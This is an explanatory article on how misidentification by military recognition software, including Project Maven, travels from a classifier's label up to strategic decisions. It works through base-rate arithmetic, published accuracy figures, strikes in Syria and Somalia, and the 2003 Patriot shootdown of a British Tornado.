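# How AI misidentification on the battlefield can affect strategic decisions

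## How a wrong label reaches a strategic decision

A shape in a drone video may be an enemy tank, an allied tank, a farm tractor or a wooden decoy, and soldiers have to tell these apart because they treat each one differently. Giving an object the wrong identity is called misidentification, and people made this mistake long before they had computers. Software now does part of the identification. Much of it relies on a classifier, a program that assigns an object to a category such as "tank" or "truck", usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how well the object fits.

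Misidentification takes several forms. A false hostile is a friendly, neutral or civilian object labeled as an enemy, and a false friend is an enemy object labeled as friendly or harmless. A stale label was once correct, but nobody updated it when the object or site changed, as when an army depot becomes a grain store but stays on the map as a depot. A missed object has no label, because no sensor covered it or the software did not separate it from the background. A false hostile can lead troops to kill civilians or commit fratricide, the killing of their own comrades. False friends and missed objects expose a force to attack and lead its headquarters to undercount the enemy.

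Most such mistakes begin at the tactical level, which the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022) describes as the level where forces plan and fight battles and engagements. An engagement usually involves a brigade or smaller unit and lasts minutes or hours. At the operational level, headquarters plan and run campaigns that connect the fighting to the aims of the war. American doctrine divides the strategic level into two parts. The government sets national policy, and commanders of whole regions decide how military activity there should serve it. Strategic decisions include whether to enter a war, widen it, accept a ceasefire or put nuclear forces on alert. The levels overlap, and some commanders work at more than one.

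### From the sensor to the commander

The path from the shape in the video to a government decision has seven steps: detection, classification, identification, tracking, the common operational picture, the target list or intelligence estimate, and the decision itself. Armies divide the work differently, and software often merges steps. The American arrangement is the easiest to follow from public documents. Suppose a brigade has left an armoured recovery vehicle, a tracked machine for towing broken tanks, under trees near the front, and a drone from an allied unit flies over it.

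Detection establishes only that something is there. The drone's software, or an operator at a screen, picks out a patch of the image that differs from the ground around it. Later steps work mainly from that patch and leave out the rest of the scene, including, in this case, a friendly repair crew a few metres to one side.

The classifier then compares the patch with patterns from its training images. Say it returns 0.62 for tank, 0.30 for recovery vehicle and 0.08 for truck. If the unit has set the program to report anything above 0.5, the operator sees a box marked "tank" and doesn't see the second-ranked label, recovery vehicle, which is correct. This result depends on which training images engineers chose months earlier and where somebody set the threshold, and most of those people are elsewhere.

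A score of 0.62 for "tank" means a 62% chance only if the program is well calibrated, so that about 62% of objects with that score turn out to be tanks. Calibration can break down when conditions in use differ from those in the training data, a problem called distribution shift. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with aerial photographs of floods. A program that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston may do badly over Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

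The US Air Force tested an experimental program for recognising surface-to-air missiles. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that the program had been trained to find a single missile from an oblique angle, but the test required it to find several from almost straight above. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a news report from December 2021, quotes Major General Daniel Simpson as saying that the program was about 25% accurate, though its stated confidence was 90%. The test is old, so the 25% is weak evidence of present accuracy. The gap between confidence and accuracy is more instructive, because an operator who had only the confidence score could not have seen it.

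Knowing a vehicle's type does not settle whose it is, since two armies may use the same model. In the identification step, an operator or duty officer assigns a side using position, behaviour and reports from friendly units. For aircraft above all, they also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder can fail, carry the wrong code or be off. The ALSA Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual that the US services share, covers situations that can hinder the coded exchange.

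The recovery vehicle has a position tracker, but its crew has switched it off to save the battery, so no friendly unit appears at that spot. The officer enters the vehicle as hostile, and nobody further up the chain of command will know that the label is based on a missing position report and a score of 0.62.

The system now records the vehicle as a track, which is a record of one moving object's position, course and assigned identity. A track manager maintains it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Global Command and Control System Common Operational Picture Reporting Requirements* (2008) lists seven possible identities for a track: friend, assumed friend, neutral, suspect, hostile, unknown or pending. "Suspect" conveys a little doubt, but none of these labels records whether the confidence score was 0.62 or 0.97. Unless someone attaches the score separately, it is not passed on with the track.

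The same instruction sets desired limits on the age of a track. For aircraft, the limit is three minutes for every identity except pending, where it is zero. For ordinary land forces, it is 4 hours for a friendly track, 2 hours for an unknown one, and 24 hours for a suspect or hostile one. It is understandable to keep hostile tracks longer, but under these limits unknown land tracks expire first, and a false hostile can outlast the friendly report that would have corrected it. Normally only the authority that reported a track may delete it or merge it with another, although the region's track manager and certain designated sites can do so when they have enough information to prove an error.

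The common operational picture is a shared display of forces and objects that combines tracks from many units and is used by several headquarters. Staff at lower headquarters match reports of the same object and send the result to a fusion centre, which serves the commander of the whole region. A global centre combines the regional pictures, and the display links those commanders with the Joint Staff and the Secretary of Defense. Staff filter the data along the way. A land headquarters normally reports ground forces down to at least two levels below its own, and beneath that a single vehicle may appear only as part of a unit's symbol. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also want officers in Washington to be able to answer senior leaders' questions from the display, disturbing field commanders as little as possible. This saves time, but it also removes a phone call in which someone might have explained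 where the label came from.

The information then goes to targeting staff, who list things to attack, and to intelligence analysts, who estimate what the enemy has and what it intends. Both groups can use a decision-support system, which is software that combines data and suggests assessments, targets or actions to a human who decides. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes how one might work. The software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. An analyst chooses a target, the software proposes aircraft and munitions, and a commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk.

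A designer can keep the confidence figure on the screen, but it can be hard to know what the final number includes. Suppose the object under the trees has a 62% chance of being a tank, a tank in that place has an 80% chance of being an enemy, and an enemy tank has a 90% chance of still being there. The chance that an enemy tank is at the marked spot is 0.62 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 45%. A system that displays only the 90% figure will mislead even a careful reader. Wording can mislead too. Probasco and colleagues contrast a flat statement that an uprising has a 90% chance of happening with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators. With the second wording, a commander can ask how many cases there were and whether the present one resembles them.

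A person makes the decision, but may do little more than agree with the software's recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect it to be worst when the software combines several analytical steps into one recommendation and time is short. Organisations can also reduce checking by policy. Probasco and colleagues cite press reports that Israeli forces oversaw their targeting systems Lavender and Gospel extensively before October 2023, and that staff stopped reviewing targets individually afterwards.

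### Forty-seven tanks

A staff can be misled by a classifier that works exactly as its makers promised. Take 1,000 vehicles in an area, of which 20 are enemy tanks. That share, 2%, is the base rate: the proportion of all observed objects that really belong to a category, before anyone consults the classifier. The classifier finds 90% of the tanks and wrongly reports 3% of the other vehicles as tanks. (These rates are round numbers for the sake of the arithmetic. They do not describe Project Maven, the Pentagon's object-recognition programme, or any other fielded system.)

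| | Reported as enemy tank | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other vehicles | 29 | 951 | 980 |
| All vehicles | 47 | 953 | 1,000 |

The program has sorted about 97% of the vehicles correctly, and a manufacturer could advertise that figure with a clear conscience. Yet of the 47 reported tanks only 18 are real, or 38%. In the form of Bayes' rule, which combines the base rate with the two error rates:

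P(tank, given a report) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98) ≈ 0.38

The harmless vehicles so outnumber the tanks that the program makes more false reports than correct ones, even though it mislabels few of the harmless vehicles and finds most of the tanks. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were enemy tanks, the same program would report 180 real tanks and 24 false ones, and 88% of its reports would be right.

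Suppose that 200 of the 980 other vehicles are friendly. If the errors were spread evenly, about six of the 29 vehicles mislabelled as tanks would be friendly, including the recovery vehicle under the trees. But errors usually concentrate on vehicles that look like tanks, so a friendly vehicle with tracks and heavy armour is more likely to be mislabelled than a lorry.

Suppose also that a headquarters treats 40 tanks in the area as the sign of an armoured battalion (again, the number is only for illustration). It has 47 reports of tanks, so it concludes that a battalion has arrived and moves its reserve to meet it. The area holds only 20 tanks, and the classifier would have reported about 30 even if there had been none.

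An analyst with the right information could correct the mistake. If the program examined N vehicles and reported R tanks, a fair estimate of the real number is (R − 0.03N) / (0.90 − 0.03). Here that gives (47 − 30) / 0.87, or about 20. If the errors are independent of one another, chance would typically throw the estimate off by about six, so 40 tanks would still be very unlikely. But besides the count, the analyst needs to know how many vehicles the program examined and, under that day's conditions, how often it finds a real tank and how often it mislabels a harmless vehicle. A map with 47 red symbols shows none of these figures. It may also show the same vehicle twice, if two sensors saw it and nobody merged the reports.

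Engineers can make the program stricter. At a setting that finds 70% of the tanks and mislabels only 0.5% of the rest, it would report 14 real tanks and about five false ones, so roughly three reports in four would be right. It would also miss six tanks instead of two. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the headquarters fears a surprise attack or a false alarm more, which is mainly for the commander to judge.

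War can produce base rates far below 2%. In the first 30 days of combat in Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries might have had to counter nine ballistic missile attacks, while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, according to Defense Science Board figures in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A system that mistook one sortie in a thousand for a missile would have raised 41 false alarms, compared with nine real attacks. The Patriot of 2003 used older automation rather than a modern trained classifier, but the same arithmetic applies to both, and to human observers.

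### Four routes upward

A single wrong attack is the shortest route from a wrong label to a strategic decision. A label that is out of date or wrongly marks a target as hostile can lead to a strike on an allied convoy, an airliner or a school, as at Minab in Iran in 2026. Governments must then answer for it to parliaments, allies and the country whose citizens died. The political consequences depend on who the victims are and where they were. Military reporting allows for a single object to become a strategic concern. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve a category of "special interest" tracks for objects of any size that bear on major negotiations or have national importance, and the Secretary of Defense may become involved in a single one.

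Many small errors can also add up to a false estimate without anyone firing a shot, as with the 47 tanks. False detections and missed targets cancel out only when they are about equally common, which they are not where real targets are rare. The example has 29 false tanks and two missed ones, so the total is much too high. Such a total may then enter the order of battle, the military's account of an enemy's units, their strength and their positions. In 2008, American analysts kept order-of-battle data in a database that automatically copied updates between lower commands and national ones. A wrong entry could therefore appear on several screens, and an analyst who saw it on two of them might take the second for confirmation. At the strategic level, such an estimate can lead a government to believe that an opponent is massing for an attack, or that a weak opponent is too strong to deter.

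A false warning of attack moves faster than other wrong labels because it skips most of the checking. Staff may send out signs of an incoming missile immediately, alongside the ordinary operational picture, and with good reason. If a warning system examines a million harmless events a year and mistakes one in a million for an attack, it will raise about one false alarm a year. Almost every year will pass without a real attack, so nearly all of the system's alarms will be false, but its operators still cannot ignore the next one. With only minutes to decide, a leader has little chance to ask which sensor or program produced the label.

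In the remaining route, the error affects the opponent's decisions. Troops fire at what they take for a hostile aircraft, and the other side sees an attack. It can't see the confidence score or the missing friendly report, so it has to guess whether the attack was a mistake or was ordered. If it assumes the attack was ordered, it may retaliate. This is one form of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side's action affects the opponent in a way that side did not intend. Probasco and colleagues suggest that routinely reporting AI incidents could help competitors explain a failure that might otherwise look aggressive.

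Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, connect AI failure with escalation in three ways. An offensive operation that uses AI can set off unforeseen failures and cause accidental escalation. Insecure, badly trained or misapplied systems can feed bad information into decisions and cause inadvertent escalation. Leaders who discover that someone has tampered with an AI system may doubt that their key forces will work or survive, and escalate deliberately if war already seems close. A wrong label fits best in the second category, but the third also matters because even a correct label can do harm if leaders lose trust in it. CSET's brief is based on scenarios, so it shows how these events could follow from one another but does not measure how often they would.

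### The claim that AI lowers the error

One reasonable counterargument is that software will misidentify fewer objects than people do. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) argues that AI could reduce target misidentification and unintended harm to civilians. It cites systems that can pause an attack when they detect civilians passing through an area or protective symbols on humanitarian sites. It presents this reduction as a possibility and gives no measured rate. It also warns that AI can misread an opponent's activity when data are incomplete or misleading.

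The claim is reasonable. Tired people forget what they learned from silhouette cards, and no analyst can watch every hour of video. Software might have flagged that a friendly recovery vehicle last reported its position 200 metres from the trees, or that nobody had reviewed the depot's entry for ten years. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College's press, points out another advantage of vehicle classifiers, which is that an operator can in principle verify the label and developers can retrain a faulty program. There is no similarly simple way to check a generative system's interpretation of enemy intentions.

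To settle the matter, researchers would need to test people alone, software alone, and people using the software on the same scenes with the same time limits. Armies mean to use the third arrangement, and automation bias can make it worse than either of the others. The scenes would need realistic base rates. A test set that is half tanks would make the program in the example above look too reliable, because about 97% of its tank reports would be right at that mix. The tests would also need to include unfamiliar terrain, bad weather and an opponent who uses decoys, and the researchers would have to publish false hostiles and false friends separately, along with the calibration of the scores.

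Assessing the effect of targeting software would require counting total errors as well as error rates. A staff that nominates 50 targets a day and gets 10% of them wrong makes five mistakes a day. If software raises the output to 200 targets and halves the error rate, the staff makes ten. Both supporters and critics of the software could truthfully cite this result, because the error rate halves while the number of mistakes doubles. For a government that must answer for each wrong strike, the total matters more than the rate.

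Field data alone will not supply the answer, because armies find out what an object really was mainly when they have a reason to check. Investigators may examine a vehicle after a disputed strike, but nobody checks most of the 47 symbols that led to the reserve being moved. If a vehicle mislabeled as a tank drives away unexamined, there is no record of the error.

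## The accuracy of Project Maven's object recognition

Armies seldom publish error rates for their recognition software, but reporters have obtained a few figures for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images. The programme began in April 2017 under Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer. In *Rules of engagement*, Cullen (2026) writes that Cukor had served in Afghanistan, where poor intelligence led to wrong targets and needless deaths among American troops and civilians. Drones were also recording far more video than analysts had time to watch. According to the Modern War Institute, Maven's initial purpose was to automate the processing of that video.

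### Computer vision and the Maven Smart System

The name Maven refers to both a set of computer-vision algorithms and the software that commanders look at. Developers train the algorithms on images in which people have labeled the objects. The algorithms then detect people, buildings and vehicles in new video or satellite photographs and assign each a category. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021) describes the purpose as cueing operators to potential targets, which leaves a person to look at each object and judge what it is.

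Satellite photographs give the algorithms less information about each object than drone video does. A tank hull is roughly 7 metres long and 3.5 metres wide. Where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, the hull fills about 270 pixels and the gun barrel is about one pixel wide. If a drone camera is close enough for each pixel to cover 5 centimetres, the same hull fills nearly 10,000 pixels, and the drone can film the tank from several sides. The satellite covers far more ground, however. *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that Maven also uses radar to detect movement and track targets.

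The Maven Smart System is the software that presents all this to commanders. Palantir, a data company, took over as technology partner after Google left the project in 2018 amid staff protests. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the system as a single tool that combines feeds from many sensors to speed up decisions. It can also rank targets and recommend weapons. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview by Hendrix (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the programme, says that every US combatant command uses the Smart System and that it now contains large language models as well as computer vision.

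An accuracy figure for the vision algorithms doesn't measure the accuracy of the Smart System, because a target on the commander's screen may come from a drone video, an intercepted call, or an entry that an analyst typed into a database years ago. Better object recognition would not correct errors in the database.

### The published figures

The best-known figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg article. Military Times, which attributes them to Pentagon data, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. Bloomberg described the narrower task of recognising a tank, compared Maven with analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and gave the figure below 30% for snow. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the corps, an early adopter of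 Maven, used the software. Manson told Hendrix that she visited the corps in about 2023 and saw an unclassified demonstration, so the figures probably describe the software of that time.

Military Times does not say which office ran the test, how many images or which sensors it used, or what "correct" means. The figure most naturally means that Maven recognised 60 of every 100 real tanks. If so, it does not account for false alarms, which made up most of the 47 tank reports in the earlier example.

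Maven can find more tanks than human analysts despite its lower accuracy (60% against 84%), because no staff has enough analysts to examine every image. If an area contains 100 tanks, analysts with time for half the images would find 42 of them, while Maven would find 60 by examining all the images. The analysts would find more than Maven only if they could examine more than about 71% of the images. In snow, where Maven's accuracy is 30%, they would need to examine only about 36%. This assumes that snow does not reduce the analysts' own accuracy, for which there is no published figure.

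The result also depends on how people and software share the work. If analysts look only at what Maven has flagged, they find about 50 tanks (0.60 × 0.84 × 100), fewer than either would find by searching all the images alone. The analysts will also reject some false alarms. If both search all the images and their misses are unrelated, they find about 94 tanks, but their misses are probably related because snow and foliage hide tanks from both. There is some evidence that the software catches things people overlook. Lawfare's review of Manson's book describes a live American raid in which an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

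Sources also give several older figures for Maven. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* covers the first version, which the team sent to the Middle East in December 2017 to process video from ScanEagle, a small reconnaissance drone. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an Intercept investigation, includes figures from Manson's book for the first generation of models.

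| Period | Task or conditions | Result | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week into combat trials | People, vehicles and buildings in ScanEagle video | About 80% correct | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use by special operators | Detections of people and vehicles | More than half wrong | Lawfare |
| First generation of models | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
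| Published in 2024 | Tanks | About 60%, and under 30% in snow | Military Times |

The figures in the table were measured in different ways, so they do not show whether accuracy rose or fell over time. The 80% and the 10% can both be true, since one comes from a particular drone's video and the other from places the models had not seen before. "More than half wrong" counts errors among the program's reports, whereas the tank figure seems to count how many real tanks it recognised. Every row except ScanEagle's also relies on Manson's reporting, so the table has fewer independent sources than rows. Weisgerber's *The US Military's AI Can't Find Targets On Its Own* independently supports her general point. It reports that nearly two years into the project, General Mike Holmes, then head of Air Combat Command, said the algorithms were not yet as reliable as teams of people.

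All these figures are out of date. Military Times still relied on the 2024 ones in 2026, which suggests that no newer public measurement was easy to find. Developers have had more than two years to retrain the models since then, so Maven may no longer miss 40 tanks in 100, but its makers have not publicly shown that it misses fewer.

### The Air Force test of 2021

The clearest public example of software failing because conditions changed is the US Air Force's experimental missile-recognition program, which was separate from Maven. The 90% figure reported for the program was a confidence score, not an earlier measurement of accuracy. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* gives no measured accuracy for the original conditions and says only that the program "performed well" in them. Major General Simpson put its accuracy in the new conditions at "maybe about 25 percent".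 Military Times says the failure happened in "real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. Reports also disagree about the target, which HotHardware describes as a surface-to-air missile and the original news report as a surface-to-surface one.

The angle was steeper, there were more missiles, and the sensor was different. Simpson did not separate the effects of these changes, so the poor result cannot be attributed to the angle alone. The angle would still matter, because it changes how much of a vehicle's side and roof the camera sees. If a camera faces the side of a launcher vehicle 3 metres high and 3 metres wide, and looks down at an angle θ below the horizon, the side takes up 3 × cos θ metres of the view and the roof takes up 3 × sin θ metres.

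At 30 degrees above the horizontal, the side accounts for 2.6 metres and the roof for 1.5, so wheels, doors and the profile of the missile make up nearly two thirds of the view. At 85 degrees, the side accounts for only about 0.26 metres and the roof fills 92% of the view. (These angles are illustrative, since the Air Force did not publish its own.) A program that relied on wheels and profiles during training has almost nothing to match at the steeper angle. A human analyst can imagine the vehicle from above because they know it is a solid object, but a classifier may have learned only which patterns of pixels went with the label.

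Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, attributes this sort of brittleness to training data with too much of one viewpoint and too little of others. More varied images would help, but they are hard to get. A company building driverless cars can send out more cars to film pedestrians, but the Pentagon cannot control the conditions in which it photographs Russian or Chinese missiles. Researchers therefore generate artificial images from real ones, although these too may not show vehicles as they appear in the field, with mud, nets or missing parts.

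The program's confidence did not drop along with its accuracy, and the usual method of calculating confidence helps explain how that can happen. Many classifiers give each category a raw score, z, and convert the scores into shares that add up to 1:

confidence in category i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Suppose the raw scores are 4.0 for a missile launcher, 1.5 for a lorry and 0.5 for a building. The formula gives the launcher 90%. Now suppose the view is so unfamiliar that every category fits badly, and all three scores fall by 3, to 1.0, −1.5 and −2.5. The launcher still gets 90%, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores and has no option for "none of these". The Air Force has not disclosed how its program worked, but many ordinary classifiers have this weakness.

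An operator who trusts a confidence score of 90% plans to catch about 10 wrong answers in 100, but at 25% accuracy there are 75. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. The program would surely have done better on that test if it had been trained on near-vertical images, but its confidence scores could still have been just as misleading with another unfamiliar sensor.

### Weather, concealment and look-alikes

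A new theatre of war can change the images as much as a new camera angle. Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. In such footage, a vehicle tends to be a dark shape on pale, dry ground with a hard shadow beside it. In footage of a muddy European field, the colours, shadows and surrounding objects are different, as are the civilian vehicles that the program must distinguish from military ones. The first models' low scores in new terrain are consistent with this explanation, although Manson's figures do not isolate the cause.

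Snow covers the edges and surfaces that distinguish one vehicle from another, and it makes a white vehicle hard to separate from its surroundings. A thermal camera can help if the engine is warm, but a tank that has stood cold overnight may be close to the temperature of the ground. As the classifier's scores fall, some tanks drop below the reporting threshold and are missed. An operator can lower the threshold to detect them, but this also produces more false alarms.

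If branches hide a tank's turret and gun, the visible half has tracks and a flat rear deck, which an armoured recovery vehicle also has. With video, the software can classify the vehicle again once it moves into the open. With a single satellite photograph, the software has to choose a category from the visible half alone.

Imaging radar avoids some of these difficulties. It sends out its own pulses, so it works at night and through cloud. However, its images consist largely of bright reflections from corners and flat plates, which can brighten sharply or vanish when a vehicle turns by a few degrees. Researchers have long tested recognition programs on MSTAR, an American collection of radar images of military vehicles from the 1990s. In the standard test, the training images come from a radar looking down at 17 degrees and the test images from one at 15 degrees, and good programs identify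 about 99% of the vehicles correctly. That two-degree change is very small compared with the Air Force's, so a high score is weak evidence of how a program would perform with a new radar in a new country.

Unlike bad weather, camouflage and decoys are chosen by an opponent. Camouflage mostly causes the software to miss objects or identify hostile ones as friendly, while decoys cause it to identify harmless objects as hostile. An army that uses both can make its opponent's headquarters undercount tanks in one place and overcount them in another. The total may then be roughly right while the locations are wrong, and a commander could send the reserve to meet decoys. An opponent can also watch which vehicles attract strikes and adapt, so tests against unhidden vehicles will tend to overstate the software's accuracy in war.

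Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He thinks it works well in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. His figure is an estimate and doesn't come from a controlled test, but he had little commercial reason to understate what such systems can do. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

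Even perfect recognition of vehicle types would not always show which side a vehicle belongs to. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both use the Soviet-designed T-72 tank. If a sector contained 30 Russian T-72s and 20 Ukrainian ones, a flawless classifier would count 50 T-72s, and a Ukrainian staff that treated them all as hostile would mislabel 20 of its own tanks. Painted markings help distinguish the two sides' tanks unless mud covers them.

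### The vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. While most of the surveillance was on the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) takes this account from Manson's book, which first revealed Maven's part in the raid.

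A survivor named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed the friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, took off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

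The software correctly detected a vehicle at Barisha. If Barakat's account is right, the error came afterwards, when somebody treated the people inside as enemies. A test of vehicle detection would still have counted the result as correct. Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which goes a little beyond the evidence, because the published account does not include the label that appeared on the screen or what else the commander knew about the vehicle. The account does support the narrower conclusion that without the detection the commander might never have learned that the vehicle was there, and that with minutes to act during a raid he had little time to find out who was in it.

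*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* matches 33 types of AI application with the stages of military operations and names Maven as an existing technique that planners could adapt to protect civilians. At Barisha, a second look at the same detection might have led someone to ask whether a car on a village road was ordinary traffic. The software made it possible to ask this, but the operation would have needed a person with the time and the duty to do so.

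### Civilian deaths in Somalia

In December 2017, the military also introduced Maven at the Baledogle air base in Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the integration of the software, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, had been tracking alleged US strikes there since 2007. For their November 2026 investigation, Shabibi and Airwars compared the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. The counts come from Bot Mutiny, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

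| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The increase in the share of harmful strikes, from about 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, is also uncertain. If strikes were independent of one another, chance alone would produce a gap of that size about a quarter of the time.

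Shabibi names other changes that could have caused the rise, and does not claim that Maven did. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. The strict rules applied for most of the earlier period, and the looser rules applied in the later one. Deaths could rise after such a change even if the classifier's error rate stayed the same, because strikes that a doubtful label would once have stopped could now go ahead.

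Maven could also have contributed to the deaths without mislabelling a larger share of objects. One of its aims was to find more targets faster, and more strikes at the same error rate mean more mistakes. In that case, the number of strikes would explain the deaths better than the algorithm's accuracy would. The very low scores from new terrain are also a poor guide to Maven's accuracy in Somalia, because developers had trained the first models on Somali footage.

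To separate these causes, researchers would need to know which strikes used Maven and compare them with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same districts. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. But in 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven had helped identify the targets in a night of strikes in the Middle East. Airwars cites reports that the bombing killed up to five medical workers of the Popular Mobilisation Forces, Iranian-backed militias that Iraq has partly integrated into its armed forces. The law of war protects medical workers even when they belong to an armed group, and a satellite image may not reveal who they are. Even in this case, the public does not know what the software's output was.

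The same lack of data undermines the claim that Maven made strikes safer. Shabibi finds no evidence for that claim, and a fall in harm would have been as hard to attribute to the software as the actual rise is. Manson argues that blaming policy choices understates the responsibility of the people who design and use AI. Cullen replies that policy choices are hard to separate from the software, because people choose its settings. The reporting threshold is one such setting.

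The casualty counts are uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) gave Airwars' range for Somalia since 2007 as 71 to 139 civilian deaths. The two minimums in the later comparison total 104 for only four of those years, so Airwars must have since added cases or raised its estimates. If these revisions added more deaths to one period than to the other, they would change the comparison.

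US Africa Command acknowledged two civilian deaths when Airwars had counted at least 71. In The Nation's *Death From Above*, Amnesty International's researchers report credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths from five strikes in one region near the capital. These differences affect strategic decisions. A government that records dead civilians as militants will overestimate the damage to its enemy and underestimate the anger it has caused, and it may continue or widen a campaign on that basis. The same records would be useless for checking the software's accuracy, because a civilian wrongly identified as hostile would count as a correct identification if nobody corrected the error.

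## Friend and enemy confused in air defence, 2003 to 2026

Friendly-fire accidents in air defence have left better records than most strikes on the ground. A force that attacks a car may never learn who was inside, but one that shoots down its own aircraft usually finds out within minutes. Investigators then have wreckage, radar recordings and witnesses both where the missile was launched and where it hit.

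None of the systems in these accidents is publicly known to have used modern machine learning. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, to Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles from the early 1970s. Patriot recognised targets by criteria that people had programmed. The accidents therefore cannot show how often a trained classifier would make mistakes. They are better evidence of how crews treat a machine's label when they have very little time to act, and of what happens when the equipment that should correct the label has failed.

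### A Tornado taken for a missile

Just before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet, ZG710, and killed its pilot and navigator. The jet was the second of two flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had begun its descent and was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

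The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. However, a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. A crew that sees one approaching has to assume that its own battery is the target.

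Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile mainly by how it flew. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the factors as speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and the fact that the aircraft was one of a pair. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a jet descending towards its runway met them. Failure to answer an IFF query was also one of the criteria, and the battery sent a query and received no answer.

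The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, which gave them little basis for recognising a false alarm, and had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, and the inquiry found that they had followed their rules of engagement.

The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria might miss an unexpected type of missile, but a battery in Kuwait had little need to recognise every anti-radiation missile in the world. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

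Sources disagree about how long the crew could have waited. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army report, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, and The Cove counts three minutes from the classification to the Tornado's destruction. These figures may measure different intervals. The length of time matters for any proposal to add a human check, because a crew can radio a neighbouring unit in a minute but can do little more than agree or refuse in ten seconds.

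Two IFF codes might have identified the Tornado. One of them, Mode 4, is encrypted. The battery's equipment for sending Mode 4 queries was working, but the aircraft did not reply. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the equipment successfully before engine start, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. Pilots had a procedure for flying home with a broken IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the fault.

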